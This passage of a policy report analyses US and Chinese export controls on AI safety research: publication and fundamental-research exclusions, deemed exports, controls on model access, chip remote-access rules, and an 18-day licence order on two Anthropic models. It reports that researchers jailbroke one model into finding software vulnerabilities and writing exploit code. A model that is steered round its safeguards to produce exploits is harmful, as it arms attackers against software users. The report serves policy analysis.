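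The National Academies worried more about tacit knowledge, especially the "recipe" that turns a scientific principle into a product. They saw much more danger in a visitor who spent a long time immersed in a research project than in one who glanced at the equipment. This fits what Hecker later concluded about Chinese visitors to American laboratories.

The panel called its preferred strategy "security by accomplishment". The United States would stay ahead by making and applying discoveries faster than its rivals, and openness would help because scientists could correct and build on one another's work. The panel gave the example of the transistor, about which Americans shared information freely in the early 1950s, and the country's electronics and computer industries went on to lead the world.

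This argument is harder to apply to China today. The panel thought that Soviet weapons designers were conservative and that secrecy kept them from learning much from Soviet academics. It also thought that American industry absorbed new technology faster than its rivals. Chinese AI companies adopt published methods quickly, and China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to remove the barrier between academic and military research. Openness may still be the better strategy, but the United States can no longer assume that its rival will be slow to use published research.

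### Four criteria, applied to an elicitation method

The National Academies recommended that the government leave university research alone unless it involved a technology that met all four of these criteria:

- The field is moving fast, and discoveries in it soon find practical uses.
- It has identifiable direct military applications, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves techniques of production.
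- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or any friendly country that could also supply it has equally secure controls.

Research stayed unrestricted if it failed any one of the tests. Work on monoclonal antibodies (laboratory-made copies of a single antibody) was advancing fast, but the panel saw no important military use for it. Aerodynamic design had obvious military uses, but the science was mature and moved slowly.

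Suppose the American group has found an unpublished elicitation method, a combination of prompts and software tools that gets much better answers from a model during the pathogen test. The method easily meets the first criterion, since a developer could put the prompts into a product within days. It probably also meets the second, because it has civilian and military uses and is a recipe in the panel's sense, giving the practical steps for getting useful work out of a model.

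The third criterion is the hardest to judge. The method seems unlikely to give the Chinese armed forces a significant advantage any time soon if it only helps models answer biology questions, but it might if it also makes models much better at finding flaws in software. The fourth criterion depends on who else knows the method. It would not be met if British evaluators had already published something similar, or if a Chinese laboratory had worked the method out.

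So the panel's criteria would leave a narrow biology method unrestricted but might cover a general breakthrough in elicitation. Even for such a breakthrough, the panel wanted only mild restrictions if the work did not need classifying. The government could bar citizens of certain countries from working directly on a project it funded. It could also ask to see manuscripts when researchers submitted them for publication, and would have 60 days to request changes, but could not require them. The panel specifically advised against using export regulations to control such grey areas in government-funded university research.

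The criteria cover only what a rival state would gain, but the main fear about a pathogen test's list of hazardous biological questions is that a terrorist might use it. The Congressional Research Service (2006) observed that the publications then causing alarm fell outside the areas that governments had traditionally controlled through classification and export law, and it was unsure how well those tools would work for such publications.

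### The 1985 directive

Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) on 21 September 1985, and it is still in force. It covers scientific and engineering research, both basic and applied, of the kind that researchers normally publish and circulate widely. Under the directive, the results of such research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the government is to classify it. The directive's central rule, quoted by Mayer Brown, forbids restrictions on unclassified research of this kind "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

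Reagan's directive is simpler than the Corson report. The panel had wanted a small grey area in which contracts would restrict some unclassified projects. Under the directive, officials must either classify the work or leave it open, unless a statute provides otherwise. This gives researchers a clear rule but deprives the government of a convenient way to handle somewhat sensitive results.

NSDD-189 is a presidential policy on federally funded research. Whether an email to Shanghai breaks export law depends on the EAR. BIS rewrote the two relevant sections, 734.7 and 734.8, in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) and has amended 734.7 several times since.

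### What counts as published

Section 734.7 of the EAR covers information that is already public or being made public. Unclassified technology or software is "published", and so outside the EAR, once anyone can obtain it and share it without restriction. A researcher can publish it by posting it on a public website, placing it in an open library, selling it by unrestricted subscription or distributing it at a conference open to the interested public.

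The section also covers work not yet published. Authors may send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to co-authors, editors or reviewers, including foreign ones, if they intend to make it public once a journal or conference accepts it. On the same condition, they may send it to other researchers doing fundamental research or to the organisers of an open conference. The group could therefore send its draft paper to a co-author in Shanghai without the EAR applying.

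Published information is not subject to the EAR, however dangerous it is, with two exceptions. Files posted online that a machine can use directly to make a firearm or its main parts stay under the EAR, as does published encryption software unless it meets separate conditions. The section contains no similar exception for hazardous biological test questions, though BIS could presumably write one.

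### What counts as fundamental research

Section 734.8 covers results that researchers intend to publish. *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023) defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly in the field. The researchers must also not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

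If the work qualifies, the exclusion covers the final paper and whatever the researchers learn along the way that they intend to publish. They can discuss an unfinished experiment with a Chinese colleague before a journal has accepted the paper. They need to be free to publish, so most difficulties concern agreements with employers and sponsors.

A sponsor can review a paper before publication for two purposes, and the researchers will keep the exclusion. It may delay publication temporarily to protect patent rights, and it may check that the paper does not reveal secrets it gave the researchers. If an AI company lets a university test an unreleased model, for example, the company may remove an accidental description of how it built the model. But if the contract lets the company block the paper because the model performed badly, the researchers are not free to publish and the exclusion does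 not apply.

Scientists at federal agencies and federally funded research centres keep the exclusion if they go through their employer's normal clearance system. Anyone else who voluntarily submits work for government review keeps it if they release the work in the form the review allows. Federally funded researchers sometimes accept specific national security controls, such as a government right to refuse publication or a ban on foreign participants. Their results qualify for the exclusion once they have satisfied those controls and are free to publish. A general reminder in a grant that export laws apply does not count as such a control.

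Results that lose the exclusion because of a restriction can qualify once the restriction expires or the sponsor removes it. This does not excuse an earlier transfer made without a required licence.

### Whether company laboratories qualify

Research at company laboratories can qualify as fundamental research, because the definition does not mention where the research takes place. According to an older set of official answers, *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, the workplace makes no difference for a researcher who plans to publish, unless the employer or another sponsor restricts publication.

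AI developers often decide only at the end of a project whether to publish, and may refuse in order to protect their products. Until the company gives permission, its employees are probably not free to publish in the sense that section 734.8 requires. The section also allows a check for secrets that a sponsor has given to researchers, but this is less useful inside a company, because an employee's new findings usually belong to the employer from the start.

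Suppose a company develops a better pathogen test. While managers are still deciding what to do with it, an engineer who explains it to someone at the Shanghai laboratory cannot safely rely on the exclusion. If the company approves the whole paper for publication without restrictions, the engineer can discuss its contents freely. If the approved paper leaves out the prompts, that freedom does not extend to them.

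Once a researcher, institution or company decides to keep part of the results restricted or proprietary, that part becomes subject to the EAR. This affects the compromise described earlier, in which evaluators publish how hard they tried to elicit a model's abilities but withhold the exact prompts. This compromise is good for safety, but the withheld prompts are subject to the EAR, although evaluators may still be able to send them without a licence.

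### What stays outside the exclusion

The exclusion covers only technology and software, so physical equipment is still subject to ordinary export rules. If the Shanghai laboratory needs an advanced chip to run the test, the American group cannot use the exclusion to send one, even if the experiment is fundamental research.

The exclusion also covers only the results of research. A company might give a research group controlled technical information to help it design an experiment. The group's own findings can be exempt, but the company's information remains controlled even after researchers use it. The same is true of a sponsor's proprietary technology. A good research contract lets the group publish everything it discovers but still requires it to protect what it was given.

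The exclusion also does not cover results that the researchers do not intend to publish, even if their reasons are not commercial. If a university group keeps its most hazardous questions private because it fears misuse, that decision makes them subject to the EAR. The exclusion does not lift the Treasury's sanctions on organisations on the SDN list.

### Posting a test or sending it to Shanghai

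The table shows how the rules treat four ways of sharing the same unclassified test. The last column assumes that the Shanghai laboratory is on the Entity List under an entry that covers everything subject to the EAR.

| What the American group does | Subject to the EAR? | Licence needed for a listed laboratory? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts the test on a public website with no conditions | No | No |
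| Sends it to a Shanghai co-author as part of a paper both intend to publish | No | No |
| Offers it to researchers who promise not to pass it on | Yes | Yes |
| Sends it only to the Shanghai laboratory and keeps it unpublished | Yes | Yes |

The group can therefore publish the test without permission, but may need permission to share it privately with one laboratory. If the main danger is that criminals will learn from the questions, the rules are stricter on the safer option. A promise not to share the questions, like the one required of participants in the biology uplift study, reduces the danger but also brings the questions under export control.

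The rule makes more sense for ordinary science. A government gains little by forbidding a foreign laboratory to receive what the laboratory can download, and publication lets other scientists find mistakes. A private transfer may include explanations that a public file lacks, and it can give one recipient an advantage over everyone else. These are good reasons to treat private transfers more strictly, but they don't make it safe to publish everything. If a group posted hazardous questions from a safety test just to avoid needing a licence, it would comply with export law but defeat the purpose of the test.

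For most evaluations, the group can avoid the problem by publishing only the design, the scoring method and a few harmless sample questions, and by itself running the dangerous questions on the laboratory's model. It would need to check separately which rules apply to providing this testing service, including the deemed-export rule if foreign staff handled the questions.

### New conditions on federal money

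The US government has left the exclusion in place and has put pressure on open research mainly by adding conditions to federal funding. The most important document is National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which Donald Trump issued in January 2021, in the last week of his first term. Its stated aim was to keep American research open while protecting it from misuse. The Biden administration kept the policy and told agencies to collect more information from federally funded universities and require them to run research security programmes.

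The requirements have since grown. Mayer Brown reported in March 2026 that over the previous year the NSF had restricted awards for people and institutions connected with "malign" foreign talent programmes, and had begun requiring research security training. In early 2026, the Education Department opened a new website where universities must report large foreign gifts and contracts, and the State Department is helping to review the reports.

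Under a 2023 policy, the Defense Department reviews the security risks of the fundamental research it funds, and its officials can refuse or change a project that export law would allow. The department updated the chart officials use for these decisions in 2025 and announced further security measures for fundamental research in January 2026. Its list of problematic foreign institutions, known as the Section 1286 list, began as guidance for military research but now affects who can get grants and what they have to disclose.

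The Protecting American Research and Talent Act, introduced in September 2025 as H.R. 5253 in the House and S. 2755 in the Senate, would go further. It would stop universities from using federal money for fundamental research in collaboration with a "covered entity", which includes the institutions on the Section 1286 list and any Chinese university that does research or other work in support of national defence. If the House committee staff's account of Chinese universities is right, that could easily include Tsinghua and Peking University. The bill was still pending in March 2026. Moolenaar and Banks introduced their SIRA Act, which has a similar aim, two months later.

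Congress has already turned down one idea of this kind. An amendment to the annual defence bill would have made universities keep track of former researchers who had done Pentagon-funded research on export-controlled items, and tell the Commerce Department if they went to work with designated foreign organisations.

Sending a paper to Tsinghua would remain legal under H.R. 5253. A federally funded group could still publish its pathogen test, and researchers in Beijing could still read it, but the group could not use the grant to write the test with them. A group funded by private donations could carry on as before, and companies and charities pay for a lot of AI safety research. The bill would therefore restrict joint work at universities, where results are usually public, and leave much of the work at AI companies unaffected.

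Funding conditions can also affect whether results qualify for the exclusion. If a grant bars foreign citizens from a project, the researchers have accepted a specific national security control and must satisfy it before their results qualify. A university that accepts a vague or overly broad restriction may therefore make its own exchanges harder, even though export law has not changed.

### Announcing a weakness without revealing it

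AI companies have now produced the "blockbuster" result that the NSA feared in 1982. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had found them while testing unreleased models. The companies had consulted the US government about what to disclose and when.

The companies disclosed that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards. Those standards use different mathematics and are meant to withstand future quantum computers. The companies did not name the vulnerable algorithms, and they said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

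Anthropic had treated another discovery differently five days earlier, on 30 November, when it published AI-assisted findings about lattice-based cryptography, the basis of much post-quantum encryption. The findings included a new quantum attack on certain schemes, but using it against today's systems would take astronomical computing resources. Publishing it let other cryptographers examine the mathematics without giving criminals an attack they could use.

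Announcing that a discovery exists still reveals useful information. The National Academies wrote in 1982 that the most important fact about a technology is probably "its very existence". Once the United States had used an atomic bomb, other governments knew that the idea worked and could invest in it with confidence. Chinese cryptographers still have to find these weaknesses themselves, but they now know that the weaknesses exist, that AI can find them, and that they should look outside the post-quantum standards.

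The companies had a good reason to reveal that much. Knowing that an attack exists gives people who run vulnerable systems more reason to switch quickly to the post-quantum standards, and they can do so without knowing how the attack works. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, supports careful disclosure of this kind but opposes slowing the research. She argues that modern cryptography is strong because people have spent decades publicly trying to break it, and that keeping one dangerous result secret should not become a reason to stop looking for others. She adds in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or "a handful of AI laboratories". Goldwasser has a commercial interest in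 the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on it.

Two companies found weaknesses independently, which supports her. If one of them had stopped, the other would still have made its discovery. But both are leading American companies with unreleased models, so this does not show that a Chinese laboratory would soon have found similar weaknesses. A pause might delay a rival that was relying on stolen work, but it would also delay the defenders. Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the Americans are and how well they can protect what they know.

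American intelligence officials are worried about theft. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked companies to pause this work, partly for fear that China would steal it. According to a Reuters story described in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused, and new rules could require security clearances and give the government a first look at findings. The NSA disputes the reports that it asked for a pause (*NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, Barrett, 2026). A compulsory first look would be close to what the study group rejected for cryptography in the 1980s, and to what Davida feared would follow.

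Others object to the secrecy itself. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that the government will not say which encryption is weak and that the experts who could explain are keeping quiet. He thinks this has caused panic, which he considers a costly way to get people to upgrade their computers. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk. Bitcoin did fall sharply that week, and in *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was.

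Under section 734.8, any technology or software in the companies' methods is probably subject to the EAR because the companies chose to withhold those methods, but the public announcement is not. They would not have lost the exclusion merely by consulting the government about disclosure if they had then published in line with its advice.

An AI safety group could copy this approach by announcing that a certain kind of safeguard fails and withholding the attack. That would be useful if developers already had a better safeguard to switch to, as operators of encrypted systems do with the post-quantum standards, but most AI safeguards have no such replacement. A developer in Shanghai that learned only that its filter could fail would have to rediscover the attack before it could fix the filter. The American group would therefore need to send it the details privately, and the EAR would apply to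 those details.

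## Deemed exports and controls on access to AI models

Emailing the details of an unpublished attack to someone in Shanghai is clearly an export. Explaining them to a Chinese visitor in Boston also counts as one, called a deemed export. Universities routinely handle deemed exports through well-settled procedures. Since 2025 the US government has also tried to control AI models themselves and remote access to the chips they run on, with more confusing results. In June 2026 it required a licence before any foreigner could use two commercial AI models, and their developer responded by switching them off for everyone.

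### Five questions about a deemed export

A university or company can work out whether it needs a licence by answering these questions in order:

1. Is the item on the Commerce Control List? The list has separate entries for equipment, software and technology, so a control on a chip does not automatically cover everything written about the chip.
2. Would the person receive technology or source code? In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, technology means the information necessary to develop, produce, use or maintain an item. Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15*, giving someone a password that opens controlled files takes the same permission as giving them the files.
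3. What is the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency? The rule exempts green-card holders. A researcher who was born in China but has since become a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. In unclear cases, BIS weighs the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties.
4. Does an exclusion apply? Published information and research intended for publication are outside the rules altogether, so it often saves time to ask this first.
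5. Would sending the same technology to the person's country require a licence? If it would, and no licence exception applies, the university or company must get a licence before sharing it.

A licence comes with conditions, which the employer has to explain to the foreign researcher in writing. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires the researcher to certify that they will not pass the technology on without authorisation.

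### A Chinese doctoral student in Boston

Suppose a Chinese citizen is studying for a doctorate in AI safety at an American university. The student reads a safety paper on a public website, runs experiments on the university's advanced chips, and spends a summer at an AI company.

The paper is published, so the EAR does not apply to it and nobody needs to ask about the student's citizenship. The same is true of unfinished work that the student's own research group is free to publish and intends to publish.

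The chips are on the control list, and the university would need a licence to send them to China. But the deemed-export rule covers technology and source code, and a student who logs in and runs experiments learns nothing about how to make a chip and only a little about how to operate one. According to an older edition of the *Deemed Exports FAQs*, information counts as "use" technology only if it covers all six of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, so a little knowledge of operation is not enough. Some entries on the control list name one of these activities separately, and then that activity can count alone.

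The answer could change if the student needed the manufacturer's confidential design documents. A safety researcher might well want them to study, for example, whether a chip could keep a trustworthy record of how much computing it has done. Hardware verification is therefore the branch of safety research most likely to run into the deemed-export rule, even though Bucknall and colleagues rate verification as one of the safest areas for cooperation. The National Law Review reported that BIS issued separate answers about deemed exports under its 2022 chip controls, and the university would have to check those too.

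The deemed-export rule applies in the same way whether the student is testing a safeguard or training a dangerous model, because neither task reveals how the chips work. If the student later emailed the trained model to a laboratory in China, that would be an ordinary export, which the university would have to check separately.

At the company, the student joins a project on an unpublished elicitation method. The company has not agreed to publish the work, so the research exclusion does not apply and the method is subject to the EAR. The company probably still does not need a licence, because most methods for training and testing AI are not on the control list. It would need to check more carefully if the project drew on confidential chip designs.

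For the House Select Committee, whose main worry is tacit knowledge, this is a large gap. The law would usually let the student spend a whole summer picking up such knowledge inside a leading AI company, so a company that wants to prevent this must use its own contracts and internal security.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

BIS first tried to control AI models in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, its AI Diffusion Rule was meant to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors while giving trusted countries access to the best American models and chips. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) explains that China was in the third, where BIS would refuse licences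 by default.

The rule added entry 4E091 to the control list, covering the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The entry applied only to closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. Only a handful of companies could train a model that large in a reasonable time. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, and perhaps 40% of that in real training. A cluster of 750 H100s would therefore perform 3 × 10^17 operations a second and take between ten and eleven years to reach the threshold.

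For safety research, the rule would mainly have stopped a company from sending the weights of a leading closed model to a Chinese evaluator. The evaluator could still have received test scores and papers, and could have downloaded any model with published weights. The exception for open models was practical, as Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, because nobody can contain a file once it has been copied around the world. Yet it meant that a company could have needed a licence to share its weights with one careful laboratory in Shanghai, but not to publish them. The rules on unpublished pathogen tests have the same effect.

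The Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before companies had to comply with most of it, but the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until it was formally rescinded in November 2026. Since then, the control list has had no entry specifically for model weights. Unpublished weights can still be subject to the EAR, so a company would probably need a licence to send them to a laboratory on the Entity List.

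### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, particularly hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released only to selected partners, for finding and fixing weaknesses in important software.

Three days later, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company for a particular export without any published general rule. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, in the United States or abroad, including the company's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

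Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it believed the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts, but that the directive had not followed such a process.

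The government acted after Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, or way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. The Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could do both.

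If that is right, the jailbreak gave Chinese hackers nothing they lacked at home, and the order prevented very little harm from this technique. But the tests are the company's own, and the government has not published its assessment. Officials may also have feared that someone would soon find a more serious jailbreak, since Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and nearly all human experts. The administration says Amazon raised concerns that Anthropic did not take seriously. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions reports that a China-linked group might have been trying to reach Mythos through the jailbreak, but these rest on anonymous sources.

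Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

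The order also interfered with safety work. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, and its foreign staff would now have needed a licence to test them again. Any foreign engineer at Anthropic who wanted to use the model to work on the jailbreak would have needed one too. Lutnick wanted to keep a dangerous capability away from foreign spies, but the order applied equally to foreigners trying to make the model safer.

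Lutnick relaxed the licence requirement in a second letter on 26 June. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees, or its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that the restrictions on Fable 5 were unchanged, and that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could name its users.

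The government withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. The letter was addressed to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In a public post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), Lutnick wrote that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" and that deemed exports no longer needed a licence either. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

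In exchange, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models. Anthropic says it will also give officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and set aside computing power for government testing. It had also trained a new filter that blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. According to Noqta (2026), a Tunisian technology site, Lutnick warned that the controls could return if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. He had reserved a similar right in the letter of 26 June.

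*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first. OpenAI agreed without a published export order.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers Lutnick relied on. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second, under section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

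The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the second ground had some factual basis, given reports of the models' hacking abilities. But section 744.22 applies to particular countries, and the firm knows of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person, including, for example, a Canadian using Fable 5 for routine accounting.

It was also unclear what the government was controlling. The 2025 rule had covered model weights, whereas the order covered the models. In export law, technology is information needed to develop, produce or use something else, and Lutnick did not identify what that other thing was. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier and had nothing to do with AI.

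The most important objection concerns remote access. When someone in Shanghai or Toronto uses Fable 5, the user receives answers while the weights stay on Anthropic's computers. BIS consistently said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026, and companies had relied on them for years.

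Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS the power to regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown argues that the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power. The bill is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that BIS lacks it, because legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm powers an agency already claims.

The government's best argument is practical. Reddie points out that access to a capability crosses the border, even though nobody abroad possesses the technology. A spy who can get a model to write a working attack has little need for its weights. That is a good reason for Congress to consider a new law, but it does not show that existing rules treat a chatbot's answer as an export of the chatbot.

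Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform around Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the government and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The company argued in its complaint, among other things, that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

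Legion dropped the case once foreign users regained access. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of its lawyers said that every company building on American AI would face the same threat of disruption until there were clear rules. The judge never decided whether the order was lawful, so the government can still claim the power, though other companies can dispute it.

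### What BIS told Congress

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, answered questions about the order at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing. The State, Defense and Energy departments also review ordinary licence applications to BIS, but Kessler said that no such review had taken place before the letter to Anthropic and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

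Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it, but insisted that the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers have tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The two accounts are compatible, because strong safeguards can still have a hole, but they leave it unclear how serious CAISI thought this hole was.

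An executive order of 2 June had asked AI companies to show their models to the government voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how officials could make the next company cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The scheme is less voluntary if the government can shut down the product of a company that declines to take part.

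Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. This is a particular problem for safety researchers, because a university planning a project with Chinese colleagues can check published rules in advance but cannot predict whether BIS will send a letter to the company whose model it plans to use. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. A laboratory that introduced such checks would have to ask its students about their citizenship before letting them use an ordinary commercial chatbot.

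If the American group with the pathogen test has retrained a model to answer dangerous questions, the safest way to let the Shanghai laboratory study that model is to keep the weights in Boston and run the laboratory's queries there. This is probably not an export under the older BIS opinions, but it could be under the reasoning in Lutnick's letter. If BIS applied that reasoning generally, hosted access would lose its main legal advantage over sharing copies of the weights, and researchers would have less reason to choose the safer method.

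BIS could control dangerous models more precisely. Mayer Brown suggests that it use 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list, to publish the technical features that make a model worrying. Developers would then know in advance which models needed a licence. Such a rule could also exempt approved safety testers, as the letter of 26 June did for the organisations on its list.

### Lending computing time after November 2026

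The rule BIS issued in November 2026 also concerns remote access, but its legal basis differs from that of the letter to Anthropic. It regulates exports of chips to data centres that serve Chinese customers. BIS already had the power to control chip exports, so this part of the rule does not depend on treating remote use as an export.

The rule applies to customers if they or their ultimate parent company are headquartered in Macau or any country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes mainland China and Hong Kong. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) refers to "companies" in its summary but to an "entity" in its fuller explanation, so a Chinese university or a state laboratory such as Shanghai AI Lab should assume that the rule covers it.

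The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 at 16-bit precision has a TPP of about 989 × 16 = 15,824, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,824).

Suppose the American group wants to lend the Shanghai laboratory 64 H100s to run safety tests. Their combined TPP is about 1.01 million, or 8% of the threshold. If the chips are in a foreign data centre with no other Chinese customers, the loan would not trigger the new requirement. But the limit seems to apply to the total that the data centre supplies to all its Chinese customers. If it already provides them with 11.5 million TPP, the loan would bring the total to about 12.5 million and could mean that a licence is needed. The group would have to ask the operator about its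 other customers, who may not want the group to have that information.

Operators also cannot avoid the threshold by splitting work between sites, because BIS counts "linked" data centres together, meaning those that share resources and work as one, according to Morrison Foerster. An operator that bought its chips legally for customers in Europe may need a licence if it later gives Chinese customers enough of that computing power to exceed the threshold. Operators that were already above the threshold when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

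BIS will consider applications case by case. It has exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, because it thinks they do not pose the same threat. Its summary mentions no similar exemption for safety testing. Such an exemption would be hard to enforce, because the operator can see that a customer is using a thousand chips but may not be able to see whether the customer is testing a model or training one. Most evaluations need far fewer chips, but a safety project that needed that many would have to convince BIS that it was doing safety work.

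The position is simpler if the chips are in the United States. The new requirement applies to exporting chips or redirecting them abroad, and a university that lets Chinese colleagues run experiments on its cluster in Boston does neither. Under the older advisory opinions, remote use would not normally be an export either, unless the colleagues could also reach controlled technology or source code. The university would still have to check the sanctions lists and the rules on military and intelligence uses. It might also decide against lending a large cluster, since BIS thinks computing on this scale can help train models for cyber-espionage and weapons development.

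The rule could make neutral venues harder to use. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report what they send. Singapore has hosted some of the most useful discussions between Chinese and Western safety researchers, and would be an obvious place for a shared testing centre. A Singaporean institute that wanted to buy chips for such a centre would now need an American licence, even if the Chinese share of the computing was well under the threshold.

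Some details of the rule may change, because BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that in their experience this had never happened before. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier data-centre deals open to challenge.

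The rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters, so it does not affect Chinese researchers as individuals. The deemed-export rule, by contrast, depends on a person's citizenship. A Chinese citizen employed by a university in London can use any amount of the university's computing power for the university's research, and none of that use counts towards the threshold. If the same person took a job in Shanghai and kept using the London cluster for the new employer, that use would count.

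## China's own controls on sending AI technology abroad

If the Shanghai laboratory improves the pathogen test and the American group asks for the new version, the laboratory becomes the exporter, and Chinese law determines what it may send.

China has a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts, with many more restricted than prohibited. A translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, describes it as one of three main documents that list what China controls. The other two cover goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The government revises the catalogue every few years. In July 2025 it added battery technologies and dropped traditional Chinese building techniques.

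On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed a much larger change. Their Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026) would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. It also created a duty to register exports, which took effect the same day.

### A draft list and a duty to register

The list is still a draft. It would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the export of the other 26. Exporters can apply for a licence to send restricted technologies abroad, but not prohibited ones. The public had until 15 November to comment. The ministries do not appear to have published a final version, but they could do so at any time.

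Until the revised catalogue takes effect, anyone who wants to export a technology on the draft list must first register on a Commerce Ministry website. This includes exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. The exporter has to name the recipient and the destination, describe the technology and its intended use, and estimate the price. Registration is required in these cases:

- The exporter transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for instance by selling a patent.
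- The exporter licenses technology in China for use abroad.
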